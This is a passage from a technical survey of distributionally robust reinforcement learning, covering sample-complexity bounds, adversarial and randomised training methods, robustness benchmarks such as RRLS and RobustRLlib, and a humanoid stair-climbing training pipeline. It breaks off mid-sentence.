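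Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, removed δ from the bound. Their two algorithms return to the biased sample average, drawing a batch of samples for each update and keeping the bias small enough not to spoil the result. This approach is also easier to program than the multilevel scheme. The better algorithm adds variance reduction. It estimates a reference target accurately from a large batch, then learns only the differences from that target. The proofs still assume that the adversary has limited power.

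The table compares bounds for KL sets. Model-based methods first estimate the transition probabilities, then use them to solve the robust equation. Wang and colleagues credit the 2021 bound to Zhou and colleagues and the 2022 bound to Shi and Chi.

| Method | Type | Samples needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration (2021) | Model-based | S²A · e^(c/(1−γ)) / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² δ²], for some constant c |
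| Robust value iteration with a penalty for scarce data (2022) | Model-based | SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² p δ²] |
| Multilevel Q-learning (2023) | Model-free | SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ ε² p⁶ δ⁴] |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning (2024) | Model-free | SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² p³] |

With γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the 2024 expression is more than a billion times smaller than the 2023 one. Both are upper bounds, so much of the difference may come from tighter proofs rather than faster learning.

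### When robustness costs more data

Upper bounds alone can't show whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, since a high bound may just be loose. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) also proves lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat. It assumes a simulator that can sample any state and action. With this simulator, ordinary learning needs about SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] samples. The number that robust learning needs depends on the type of set.

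With total variation sets, robust learning never needs more data than ordinary learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Once δ exceeds 1 − γ, it needs less by a factor of δ/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.2. It needs less because the adversary can send the system from any state to the worst one with probability δ at every step. This limits how much better one state can be than another, so the algorithm has less to estimate.

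With a chi-squared set of radius about 1, robust learning needs at least 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as ordinary learning, or roughly a hundred times as much at γ = 0.99. Rare events may explain why. At radius 1, an event with a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 can have a worst-case probability of about 1 in 100. A thousand samples would probably miss this event, yet it can have a large effect on the worst-case value.

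All these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1, which is a problem for a shop that plans to trade for years and cares about its average daily profit. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, handle the long-run average by solving a discounted problem whose discount factor rises with the amount of data. With n samples for each state and action, they set γ = 1 − 1/√n, so 10,000 samples give γ = 0.99. Their guarantee replaces the horizon with a "span", the largest difference in long-run advantage between two starting states.

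For total variation sets, the span is at most 1/δ. For KL sets, it can grow exponentially with the number of states, as an example from Lu and colleagues shows. Their KL guarantee also requires a radius small enough that the adversary can't assign zero probability to any outcome that is possible under the nominal model. In simulations with 3 states, and with 20 states and 30 actions, the error shrank at roughly the predicted rate of 1/√n.

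### Learning from an incomplete log

A log covers only the actions an earlier policy took. If a retailer's old rules never sent coupons to occasional shoppers, the log provides no nominal distribution for that action. The uncertainty set then has no centre, so choosing a larger radius doesn't help.

When data are scarce, an algorithm that picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is high by luck. Suppose one coupon went to four customers and earned $6 on average, while another went to 1,600 customers and earned $4. The $6 may be luck. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. With a penalty of $8/√n, the first coupon scores $2.00 and the second $3.80, so the algorithm sends the second. Shi and Chi apply a penalty of this kind to worst-case values. The penalty covers only uncertainty about the home market, so the radius must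 still allow for how the new market differs.

With a penalty, the log only needs to cover the states and actions that a good policy would use, because the algorithm avoids the rest. For robust learning, the log must also cover the states that this policy would reach in the perturbed environments. If customers in the new country often go six months without buying and customers at home never do, the home log has no data on how to win them back. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that nobody can generally guarantee such coverage in practice, because the deployment environment is unknown.

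### States that training never reaches

Collecting more data in the training environment may not fill the gaps, because the environment may never produce the situations that matter. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that learning can then be impossible. They call this problem support shift, in which some states that are common in deployment never or almost never occur in training.

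Their example has a good state, which pays 1 per step, and a bad state, which pays nothing. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the learner can't find out which because the system never leaves the good state in training. A total variation adversary of radius δ moves the system to the bad state with probability δ, so the learner needs to know the right action to get the best worst-case value.

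Suppose δ = 0.1 and the two actions lead back with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Choosing the wrong one lowers the worst-case value by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 per episode. A learner can only guess which to choose, and more training episodes wouldn't improve the guess. A robot that never falls in the laboratory has the same difficulty learning to get up. A simulator that can start in any state removes the problem, because the learner can begin in the bad state and try both actions.

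Lu and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the worst state has a robust value of zero. No action can earn anything in that state, so there is nothing to learn there. A robot that breaks when it falls fits this assumption, as does a customer who leaves for good. A robot that could get up again doesn't. Their stock-control application satisfies the assumption by treating an excessive backlog as a permanent failure. With this assumption and H steps per episode, their algorithm needs about min{H, 1/δ} · H²SA/ε² episodes. As with a simulator, a larger total variation radius δ reduces the data required.

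Ghosh and colleagues drop the zero-value assumption and use chi-squared and KL sets instead. They say that rarely visited states don't cause the same problem for these sets. That is true of states that training can never reach, but only because neither set includes environments that reach them, so the guarantee doesn't cover those environments. Rare states that training can reach still require more data under KL sets, because the lower bound on the number of samples grows in inverse proportion to the smallest transition probability under the best robust policy.

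For chi-squared sets, Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets, their upper bound has an extra factor of e^(2H²), where H is the number of steps per episode. This factor is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps, so the "near-optimal" in the paper's title is true for KL sets only if one ignores the dependence on H.

### Neural networks and continuous actions

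A robot's joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so its Q-values can't be listed in a table. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm in which one neural network estimates values and another chooses actions. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random. DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed log, with KL sets around the transition distributions.

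In a continuous problem, the log almost never contains the same state and action twice, so it records only one next state for nearly every pair. With only one next state, the estimate for coupon A came out at $5 and lost all its robustness. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates plausible next states, and compute the worst-case target from a batch of them. This reduces the bias but introduces errors from the generated states.

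DR-SAC also has to find the dual's single unknown number for every state and action. It trains another network to predict this number, which takes less than 2% of the training time needed to solve each problem separately and performs about as well. On a simulated moon-landing task, DR-SAC took 36 minutes to train, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary soft actor-critic and 238 minutes for RFQI, an earlier robust method that uses total variation sets.

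The paper's headline result is a reward up to 9.8 times that of ordinary soft actor-critic. It comes from the moon-landing task with engine power cut by 30%. Other gains are smaller:

- With a 20% change in engine power, DR-SAC earned an average of 240, and every other method earned less than 180.
- With a 20% change in the length of a pendulum, its performance was 35% better than that of ordinary soft actor-critic.
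- On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back joints varied by up to 50%. Ordinary soft actor-critic fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%.

These results are evidence of practical robustness, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't explain them. The convergence proof assumes a finite number of actions, and Cui and colleagues don't show that the altered engines or joints lie within the KL sets.

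The radius remains hard to choose. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, found that training with a large fixed radius can do worse than ordinary training even in perturbed environments. They tested PPO, another common algorithm, on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated legged robots. They added noise to the actions, observations or physics, at five levels each. The fixed-radius version scored lower than ordinary PPO in all 15 settings on both robots. On Hopper, with one action in ten replaced by a random one, its average score was 353, compared with 790 for ordinary PPO.

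Their remedy is a curriculum that starts with a small radius and raises it during training. To set the pace, the algorithm uses the number from the dual, because it measures how quickly the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. For coupon A at a radius of 0.1, this number is about 10.6, so raising the radius by 0.01 costs about $0.11. After each round of training, the rule is:

new δ = δ − k · { γ/(1 − γ) · average dual number + 2c · (δ − target δ) }

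Here k sets the step size and c sets the strength of the pull towards the target. When extra robustness would reduce reward a lot, the average dual number is large and limits the radius. As that reduction shrinks, the radius grows.

In the same Hopper test, the curriculum averaged 963. Across tasks and perturbations, Satheesh and colleagues report an average return 24.1% higher than with ordinary training and with robust training on fixed or simpler schedules. Some of the individual gains are uncertain because each PPO result averages only five training runs. On a simulated humanoid with the mildest observation noise, the curriculum's return was 333 ± 168, compared with 208 for ordinary PPO.

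Under this rule, the radius settles where the two terms in the braces cancel, which is below its target whenever the average dual number is positive. A larger c brings the radius closer to the target but also raises it faster, which brings back some of the instability the curriculum is meant to avoid.

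## Adversarial training and randomised simulation, and how they compare in tests

DR-SAC and the robust Q-learning algorithms train only on data from the nominal environment. An engineer with a simulator can take the more direct approach of training in altered environments, such as ones with a heavier robot or a slicker floor. Zouitine and colleagues write that methods that train only in the nominal environment have a firmer mathematical basis but perform worse, because they can't use experience from the altered environments.

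### Four training loops

Let ξ be the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction, and let R(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π under those settings.

Domain randomisation is the simplest method. At the start of each episode the simulator draws new settings at random, for example a torso mass between 0.7 and 1.3 times the normal one. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on whatever comes up. The objective is

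max over π of E_ξ[ R(π, ξ) ]

Randomisation maximises average reward across simulators, so it can produce a policy that fails badly in a few of them. Suppose one policy earns 100 in nine simulators out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while another earns 80 in all ten. Randomisation would select the first, because its average is 90, and a worst-case method would select the second. The result also depends on the range of simulators the engineer picks, since the policy never trains outside that range.

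Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and co-authors introduced in 2017, adds a second neural network that pushes the robot. At every step this adversary observes the state and applies a force of limited size, for instance to the foot of a hopping robot. Its reward is the negative of the robot's. If μ is the adversary's rule for choosing forces, the objective is

max over π of { min over μ of R(π, μ) }

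The two networks take turns training. The policy trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed policy. When training fails, it is usually because the adversary learns faster than the policy and overwhelms it.

In a noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary has no force of its own. It proposes motor commands, and the robot carries out a mixture:

executed action = (1 − α) · policy's action + α · adversary's action

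The objective is the same max-min as in RARL. With α = 0.1, if the policy outputs full forward torque (1) and the adversary outputs full reverse (−1), the motor delivers 0.8. The adversary can therefore create only disturbances that the motors can produce. Training this way suits a robot with unreliable motors, but prepares it poorly for a heavier body or a slippery floor.

M2TD3 is a max-min version of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Its adversary chooses the simulator settings themselves, from an allowed range Ξ:

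max over π of { min over ξ in Ξ of R(π, ξ) }

This objective is the closest of the four to a robust MDP. M2TD3 learns a value estimate Q(s, a, ξ) with the settings ξ as an extra input. The adversary adjusts ξ to lower the estimate, and the policy adjusts its action to raise it. If the estimate is wrong for settings that training has rarely tried, the adversary may settle on the wrong ones. The adversary can also choose different settings in different states, so M2TD3 solves the time-varying problem even when the real robot's mass stays constant. In tests it learns more slowly at first than ordinary TD3 or randomisation, and its results vary a lot between training runs.

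### Adversaries that are too strong

Alternating updates are supposed to end at a saddle point, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Zouitine and colleagues note that training by small steps can also stop elsewhere. For example, if the adversary pushes a walking robot from the left and no small change to the push does more damage, both networks may stop improving, even though a push from the right would knock the robot over. One remedy is to train against a population of adversaries.

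The adversary can also learn too quickly, because knocking over a robot that can barely stand is much easier than learning to stand. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, explain that RARL's adversary can converge before the policy does, and its disturbances then become too violent to learn from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, observed this on a simulated walker, where much of the training data came from states with a low, tilted torso and almost no forward speed. A policy learns little about running from such data.

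Engineers often limit the adversary manually. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, ran one version of RARL on a car-racing task with three such limits. The adversary started only after 300,000 steps, its force stayed off with probability one half, and the policy got five blocks of updates for every one the adversary got.

Lee and Lee build the restraint into the objective. Their method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximise a ratio:

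total discounted cost to the robot / total discounted squared force

An adversary that doubles its force quadruples the denominator, so the stronger push pays off only if it more than quadruples the robot's cost.

RACER, a method by Wu and colleagues, restrains the adversary only when the robot is in a risky state. It adds a risk term that grows when, for example, the torso drops below a set height, and this term lowers the adversary's reward. When the researchers instead strengthened attacks in risky states, training became unstable. RACER also penalises disagreement between its two value networks, because attacks make their estimates diverge.

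Wu and colleagues tested each finished policy by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. On a running task for a two-legged walker, RACER scored 300 ± 47 over five training runs, compared with 258 ± 50 for RARL. On a balancing task, RACER scored 498.5 and RARL 497.8. RACER had the highest average among the adversarially trained policies on all four tasks, but most of its leads are small compared with the spread between runs. Two of the three earlier methods meant to improve on RARL, one that adds noise to the updates and one that raises the adversary's strength gradually, did worse than plain RARL on every task. Gains reported in a method's own paper therefore don't necessarily hold when the task and tuning change.

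An attack can also remove the reward that a program learns from. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study Overcooked, a video game where the program controls cooks who make and serve soup. The perturbation is as mild as an onion left on a counter. If it confuses the program so badly that no soup reaches the serving hatch, the program gets no reward and learns nothing from more trial and error in that kitchen. Their remedy first uses supervised learning to train the program to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it would in the normal one. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes over once the program can earn some reward again.

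### Penalties that do the work of an adversary

A policy can be made robust without an adversary. Regularisation adds a penalty to the learning objective to discourage extreme solutions. Zouitine and colleagues cite a result by Derman and colleagues that robustness and regularisation can be equivalent.

A one-step problem shows how. Suppose the estimated reward of each action i is rᵢ, and the squares of the errors in these estimates add up to at most δ². An adversary picks the errors before the policy draws its action. If the policy chooses action i with probability πᵢ, its worst-case expected reward is

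Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ · √(Σ πᵢ²)

The subtracted term is a penalty that depends only on the policy, so there is no minimum left to compute. The penalty is largest when the policy always takes the same action and smallest when it chooses all actions equally often. With estimated rewards of 5 and 4 and δ = 2, always taking the better action guarantees 3.00, while taking it 70% of the time guarantees about 3.18.

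Soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions has a similar effect, which helps explain why this standard algorithm is fairly robust. This complicates comparisons of standard methods with robust ones, because a standard method may already have some robustness built in.

### RRLS: worst cases and averages

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues used RRLS to compare the four methods with ordinary TD3 on five simulated robots. They varied three settings widely for each robot. For the two-legged Walker, these were torso mass, thigh mass and ground friction, which ranged from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7). They trained each method for five million steps with each of ten random seeds. They tested each policy on an evenly spaced grid of settings and recorded its lowest and average scores.

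Raw scores differ enormously between robots, so the comparison uses a normalised score:

(method's score − TD3's score) / |M2TD3's score − TD3's score|

Ordinary TD3 therefore gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 by definition. A score of 0.5 means half of M2TD3's improvement over TD3.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
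| Ordinary TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The methods rank roughly as their training objectives would suggest. M2TD3 trains for the worst settings and performs best in them, and randomisation, which trains for the average, has the highest average performance. RARL has a better worst case than TD3 but a lower average, so a robot trained with RARL would perform worse in most of the simulated conditions.

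NR-MDP scores below ordinary training on both measures, though much of its low worst-case score comes from one robot, a humanoid that has to stand up, on which it scored −2.22. M2TD3 beat TD3 by only 11% on that robot, and the formula divides by this small gap, which magnifies every difference. On the other four robots, NR-MDP's worst-case scores ranged from −0.31 to −0.04.

The test also differed from NR-MDP's training, in which an adversary disturbs the policy's actions. NR-MDP's HalfCheetah policy scored about 10,990 against that adversary but averaged 1,389 across the test's grid of mass and friction values.

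The raw scores show how M2TD3 and randomisation trade off the worst case against the average:

| Robot | Worst case, randomisation | Worst case, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 20 | 2,323 | 7,501 | 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,211 | 2,032 | 6,170 | 4,001 |
| Hopper | 245 | 274 | 1,688 | 1,193 |
| Humanoid standing up | 64,887 | 71,901 | 110,940 | 109,598 |
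| Walker | 1,318 | 2,214 | 4,611 | 4,311 |

On Ant, M2TD3 loses about a quarter of the average score but avoids a near-total failure in the worst case. On Hopper, it loses 29% of the average score and gains 29 points in the worst case. On HalfCheetah, it loses 35% of the average score with no improvement in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so stable that it doesn't need a cautious policy.

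Scores vary so much across training runs that some of these comparisons are uncertain. On the humanoid, M2TD3's worst-case score has a standard deviation of about 24,000, more than three times its lead over randomisation. M2TD3's worst-case lead exceeds twice its standard error only on Ant, while its average score trails randomisation's by more than twice the standard error on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tests therefore give stronger evidence that worst-case training lowers average performance than that it improves worst-case performance.

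M2TD3 still beat ordinary TD3 on both measures, so over ranges this wide, training only on the normal settings is a poor choice even if only average performance matters.

### The price in the nominal environment

RRLS doesn't strictly measure how much performance a robust policy loses on the unperturbed robot, because it reports no separate score for that robot. On Hopper, the normal torso mass of 3.53 is outside the tested range of 0.1 to 3.0.

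Lee and Lee do measure it, on two simulated pendulums that a moving cart has to keep upright. They trained each method 20 times, starting from DDPG, an older relative of TD3. They then removed the adversaries and tested the policies with no disturbance, under a constant sideways force, and with altered masses. The table gives average costs for the single pendulum, so lower is better.

| Training | Undisturbed | Strongest constant force | Worst combination of masses |
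|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomised masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Mixed-in adversarial actions (as in NR-MDP) | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random forces, no learned adversary | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Randomising the masses raised the undisturbed cost by 28% and cut the cost under the worst masses by 39%. It also nearly doubled the cost under a constant force, which the randomisation had not included. RARL did not raise the undisturbed cost, but it gave almost no benefit in the other cases. Mixing in adversarial actions multiplied the undisturbed cost by 13 and made the policy perform worse under both kinds of shift.

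Even with 20 runs per method, Lee and Lee found no statistically significant difference between CoDRA and the best competing method on this pendulum. The smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

On a harder task, with two linked pendulums and a penalty for falling, CoDRA outperformed ordinary training even without disturbances. Its undisturbed cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost with ordinary training. Under a force of 4 units, the pendulums fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA's policy, and in 54% to 100% with the policies from ordinary training, randomisation, RARL and the action-mixing methods. The ordinary policy's high undisturbed cost suggests that 100,000 training steps were too few for it to master the basic task, and that well-chosen disturbances helped CoDRA learn. Training with random forces gave part of the same benefit, with an undisturbed cost of 0.91.

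CoDRA's advantage had limits on this task too. It fell in 78% of episodes at 6 units, which was beyond the range its adversary could use in training. When the upper link was heavy and the lower one was light, CoDRA did significantly worse than a method that sometimes replaces the policy's action with an adversary's.

The effect of robust training on cost ranged from a thirteenfold increase to a large reduction, depending on the method and on how well ordinary training had solved the task.

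### Disturbed sensors and actions

Other things besides masses and friction change when a robot moves to a new setting. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects over 60 tasks in which a disturbance can affect the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. The disturbance may be random noise, a lasting change to the robot's body, an outside event or a deliberate attack.

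The first tests used ordinary algorithms. On HalfCheetah, PPO's performance fell quickly as random noise in the observations or actions increased, and it fell most when the noise appeared only in testing. A policy trained with the noise can adjust to it, which is the reasoning behind domain randomisation.

In one experiment, a language model acted as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the robot to act on. On the Ant task, these false states reduced PPO's performance more than uniform random noise from the same range did.

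The robust methods had trouble too. OMPO, for example, lost much of its performance when gravity and wind, or the lengths of the robot's body parts, kept changing. In two robot-arm tasks, several features of the scene changed together, such as a door's distance and the height of its handle. RSC, which rewrites its training data to break misleading correlations, learned more steadily than two alternatives in these tasks. The disturbances in all these tests were also present during training, so the results show how well a method learns in a disturbed environment, not how well it handles a disturbance that was absent from training.

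*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested filters that clean up attacked observations before they reach a trained policy, which is left unchanged. Across 192 combinations of attack and defence, some common filters did more harm than the attacks. Averaging observations over a few steps worked consistently well.

### RobustRLlib: 14 robust methods on the same tests

The broadest comparison so far, RobustRLlib by Chen and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. They ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 perturbation configurations, each of which is one altered setting on one task. The tasks cover legged robots, robot arms and hands, mazes and vehicles. Half of the configurations were for methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, and half were for offline methods. The study included RARL and domain randomisation but not M2TD3 or NR-MDP, so it can't confirm or overturn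 M2TD3's lead in RRLS.

Chen and colleagues trained each method five times using its usual procedure, then froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per configuration. They converted the returns to a common scale. On Hopper, for example, a random policy's return is set to 0 and an expert policy's to 100.

They also sorted the configurations into four levels of severity. For the three robots with legs, the mildest level changes gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe changes them by 40%. Robust and standard methods both did worse as the shifts grew, and the robust methods' average lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

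The protection was therefore weakest where a robot would need it most. This is unsurprising for domain randomisation, because its training on the legged robots used changes of no more than 10%, and three of the four test levels lay outside that range.

Some of the lead also has nothing to do with robustness. Robust methods are usually modifications of a standard algorithm, and some start from a better one than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared methods with their own base algorithms where a matching one was available:

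| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, perturbs the simulator (RARL, randomisation) | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Interactive, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |
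| Offline, alters the logged data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |

A strong base algorithm accounts for about three quarters of the 9.8-point lead of the offline methods that generate possible futures. The gains in two of the offline rows each come from a single method. Offline methods may gain less because a fixed log contains few examples of the test conditions, and because these methods are already cautious about actions the log doesn't cover.

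Even the gains over a base algorithm could be partly due to longer training. Methods based on ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations, were trained for about five million steps, following their published settings. PPO, the algorithm they modify, was trained for two million.

### Methods that protect against something else

The designers of a robust method usually say which kind of shift it is for. Chen and colleagues checked these claims with a separate set of tests on Hopper, disturbing observations, actions, dynamics and timing in turn.

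Among the interactive methods, soft actor-critic with domain randomisation did best against changed dynamics, as its design would suggest. It also did best when the robot's actions arrived late, although its training had varied only gravity, body dimensions and motor strength. A version of ATLA with memory did best against false observations, its intended target, and also against disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't fully predict its strengths. Apart from a door-opening task, these tests used a single simulated robot, so the ranking may not hold for other robots.

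A robot in a new place rarely faces one change at a time, so Chen and colleagues combined shifts on two tasks, Hopper and Pusher. They used ranges that other researchers had chosen for moving policies from simulators to physical robots. In Hopper, they altered friction, masses and motors, pushed the robot occasionally, added noise to the torques and delayed actions by 8 to 16 milliseconds. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes an object to a target.

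The tests covered ATLA with memory, the strongest interactive method, and RORL, the strongest offline one. On both tasks, both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores, and the combined disturbances did more damage than any single one. Changed dynamics were the most harmful single source, but the other disturbances affected the two tasks differently. Delay alone lowered the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, since a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Moving the target by 25 centimetres lowered the arm's score by about a quarter.

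The combined test for the arm is very severe, with listed ranges that multiply link masses by 0.03 to 32 and joint damping by up to 1,800. The Hopper test's results are more worrying because it is closer to an ordinary move to a new setting, with most masses and motor strengths within 20% of normal.

### A humanoid, a drawer and a battery

Chen and colleagues also tested two more realistic simulated robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid that walks and a Franka arm that opens a drawer. For these robots, they recorded safety separately from performance. The humanoid's safety was the share of 20-second episodes in which it stayed upright despite action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The arm's safety was the share of episodes in which its total penalty for straining against its joint limits did not exceed a set threshold.

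Two of the methods include such a cost in training. RAMU is cautious about both reward and cost when the next state is uncertain. SPiDR combines domain randomisation with a penalty for disagreement between simulators. At each step it compares the next states that several randomised simulators predict, and adds a multiple of their variance to the cost:

penalised cost = cost + 0.075 · Var(predicted next state)

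If all the simulators predict the same outcome for an action, the penalty is zero. If their predictions differ, the action incurs a penalty, and the policy learns to avoid that action even when the average prediction is harmless.

On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns in unfamiliar conditions survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomisation performed as well as SPiDR, which opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. However, the PPO policy exceeded its joint-limit budget in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84% of them.

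The randomised policy was rewarded for opening the drawer. Training across many simulators made it reliable at that task but did not add the joint-limit budget to its objective. The two policies would have scored equally on a test that recorded only whether the drawer opened. SPiDR still exceeded the budget in about one episode in six, and the results for both robots come from only three training runs per method.

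The last test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight factors. The model kept 95% of its normal score under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, yet barely lowered the score. The size of a change in the input is therefore a poor predictor of how much the score will drop. Blur may have lowered the score so much more because it removes the edges that show where the battery and its slot are.

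This test covered one model trained by imitation and included no robust method for comparison. The score measured how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, so it didn't directly measure whether the robot inserted the battery.

### What simulated tests leave out

A test in a simulator can vary only what the simulator models, so it cannot show how a policy handles a loose cable or a worn gear if the simulator leaves these out. Training and testing also usually share a physics engine, so an error in how it calculates contact between foot and floor affects both. A policy that exploits the error will score well in every configuration but may fail on a real floor.

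Neither RRLS nor RobustRLlib could confirm the theoretical worst-case guarantee. In RRLS, "worst case" means the lowest score on a grid of settings, and a worse combination may lie between the grid points. RobustRLlib's main comparison changes one factor at a time and averages the scores, so it measures how performance declines without searching for the worst environment.

The tests provide little information about how often each shift occurs. An average over evenly spaced settings gives near-zero friction the same weight as the friction of an ordinary floor. If the robot will nearly always walk on ordinary floors, both the ranking and the performance given up for robustness could change. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this problem in the battery task by measuring delay and command noise on the physical robot. The measured delay was 83 milliseconds, and both measurements matched the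 second of the four test levels, so the two harsher levels went beyond the conditions measured on that robot. Most of the other tests have no such measurement.

None of these test suites simulates customers in a shop. A simulated robot still follows known mechanics when its mass changes, but no comparable equations describe how shoppers in a new country will respond to a coupon. Evidence that randomisation beats RARL on a hopping robot is therefore no reason to expect the same ranking in a promotions engine.

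## Walking robots on unfamiliar ground

Running a walking policy on real ground also tests it against whatever the simulator left out. Engineers usually train walking controllers in simulation with domain randomisation, then run them on a robot. The results are therefore partly a test of randomisation. A few studies have compared randomisation with training that concentrates on bad cases, using the same robot for both.

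### One pipeline in detail

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained the AgiBot X2, a humanoid robot, to climb stairs, cross gaps and walk outdoors. They trained the policy with PPO, running 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card. Each round collected 24 steps from every copy, and about 20,000 rounds gave roughly two billion steps, or about 15 months of walking at the robot's rate of 50 actions per second.

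At each step, the policy receives 72 numbers: the torso's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed and turn, and the position, velocity and previous command of each of 21 joints. It also receives recent values of these numbers and a 36-by-36-pixel depth image from a camera at the waist. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a feedback controller converts the targets into motor torques.

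The robot does not directly measure its speed or the friction of the floor. Extra networks estimate the speed and the shape of the ground from recent sensor readings and images. During training, the value networks also receive the true speed, foot contacts and terrain heights from the simulator. The robot needs no sensors for these because the value networks are used only in training.

The simulator draws each physical setting at random from a range. The table compares these ranges with those that *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used as a baseline for TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kg and walks without a camera.

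| Setting | Yu and colleagues | Cha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | Coefficient of 0.2 to 1.25 | 0.6 to 1.4 times normal |
| Mass | Torso: 2 kg lighter to 12.5 kg heavier; other parts: 0.9 to 1.1 times normal | 0.6 to 1.4 times normal |
| Centre of mass | Torso: ±10 cm; other parts: ±1 cm | ±3 cm |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 2 control steps (up to about 40 ms) | 0 to 10 ms |
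| Pushes | Up to 0.4 m/s, every 12 seconds | Up to 0.5 m/s |
| Camera | Position ±1 cm, angle ±1° | None |

In the 2025 paper *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, varied friction represents floors of different materials, varied motor strength represents imperfect torque, and delay represents the time signals take to travel.

The ranges differ widely between projects. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses friction coefficients from 0.05 to 2.0 and motor strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) delays motor commands by up to 3 milliseconds and the robot's view of the terrain by up to 100 milliseconds. *Push the Limit* (2026) uses pushes of up to 1 m/s for a sprinting humanoid, and its randomly rough ground varies in height by no more than 3.5 cm.

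The terrain gets harder during training, because a robot that can't yet stand learns little from stairs. Yu and colleagues use five types of terrain, each with 20 levels of difficulty. Slopes steepen to 20 degrees, stairs and scattered obstacles grow from 5 to 20 cm high, gaps widen from 10 to 80 cm, and platforms rise from 5 to 40 cm.

*LocoWM* (2026) gives the standard rule for such a terrain curriculum. A robot moves up a level if it walks more than half the length of the terrain, and down a level if it covers less than half the distance it was commanded to walk. On an 8-metre patch, a robot commanded to walk 6 metres moves up if it walks more than 4 metres and down if it covers less than 3. In between, it stays at the same level. Each robot therefore spends most of its time on ground that is difficult but not impossible for it.

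The reward pays for following the commanded speed and subtracts penalties for slipping, stumbling and jerky movement. Yu and colleagues add a bonus for safe footing. A grid of 50 points covers each sole, and ρ is the share of points without ground close beneath them:

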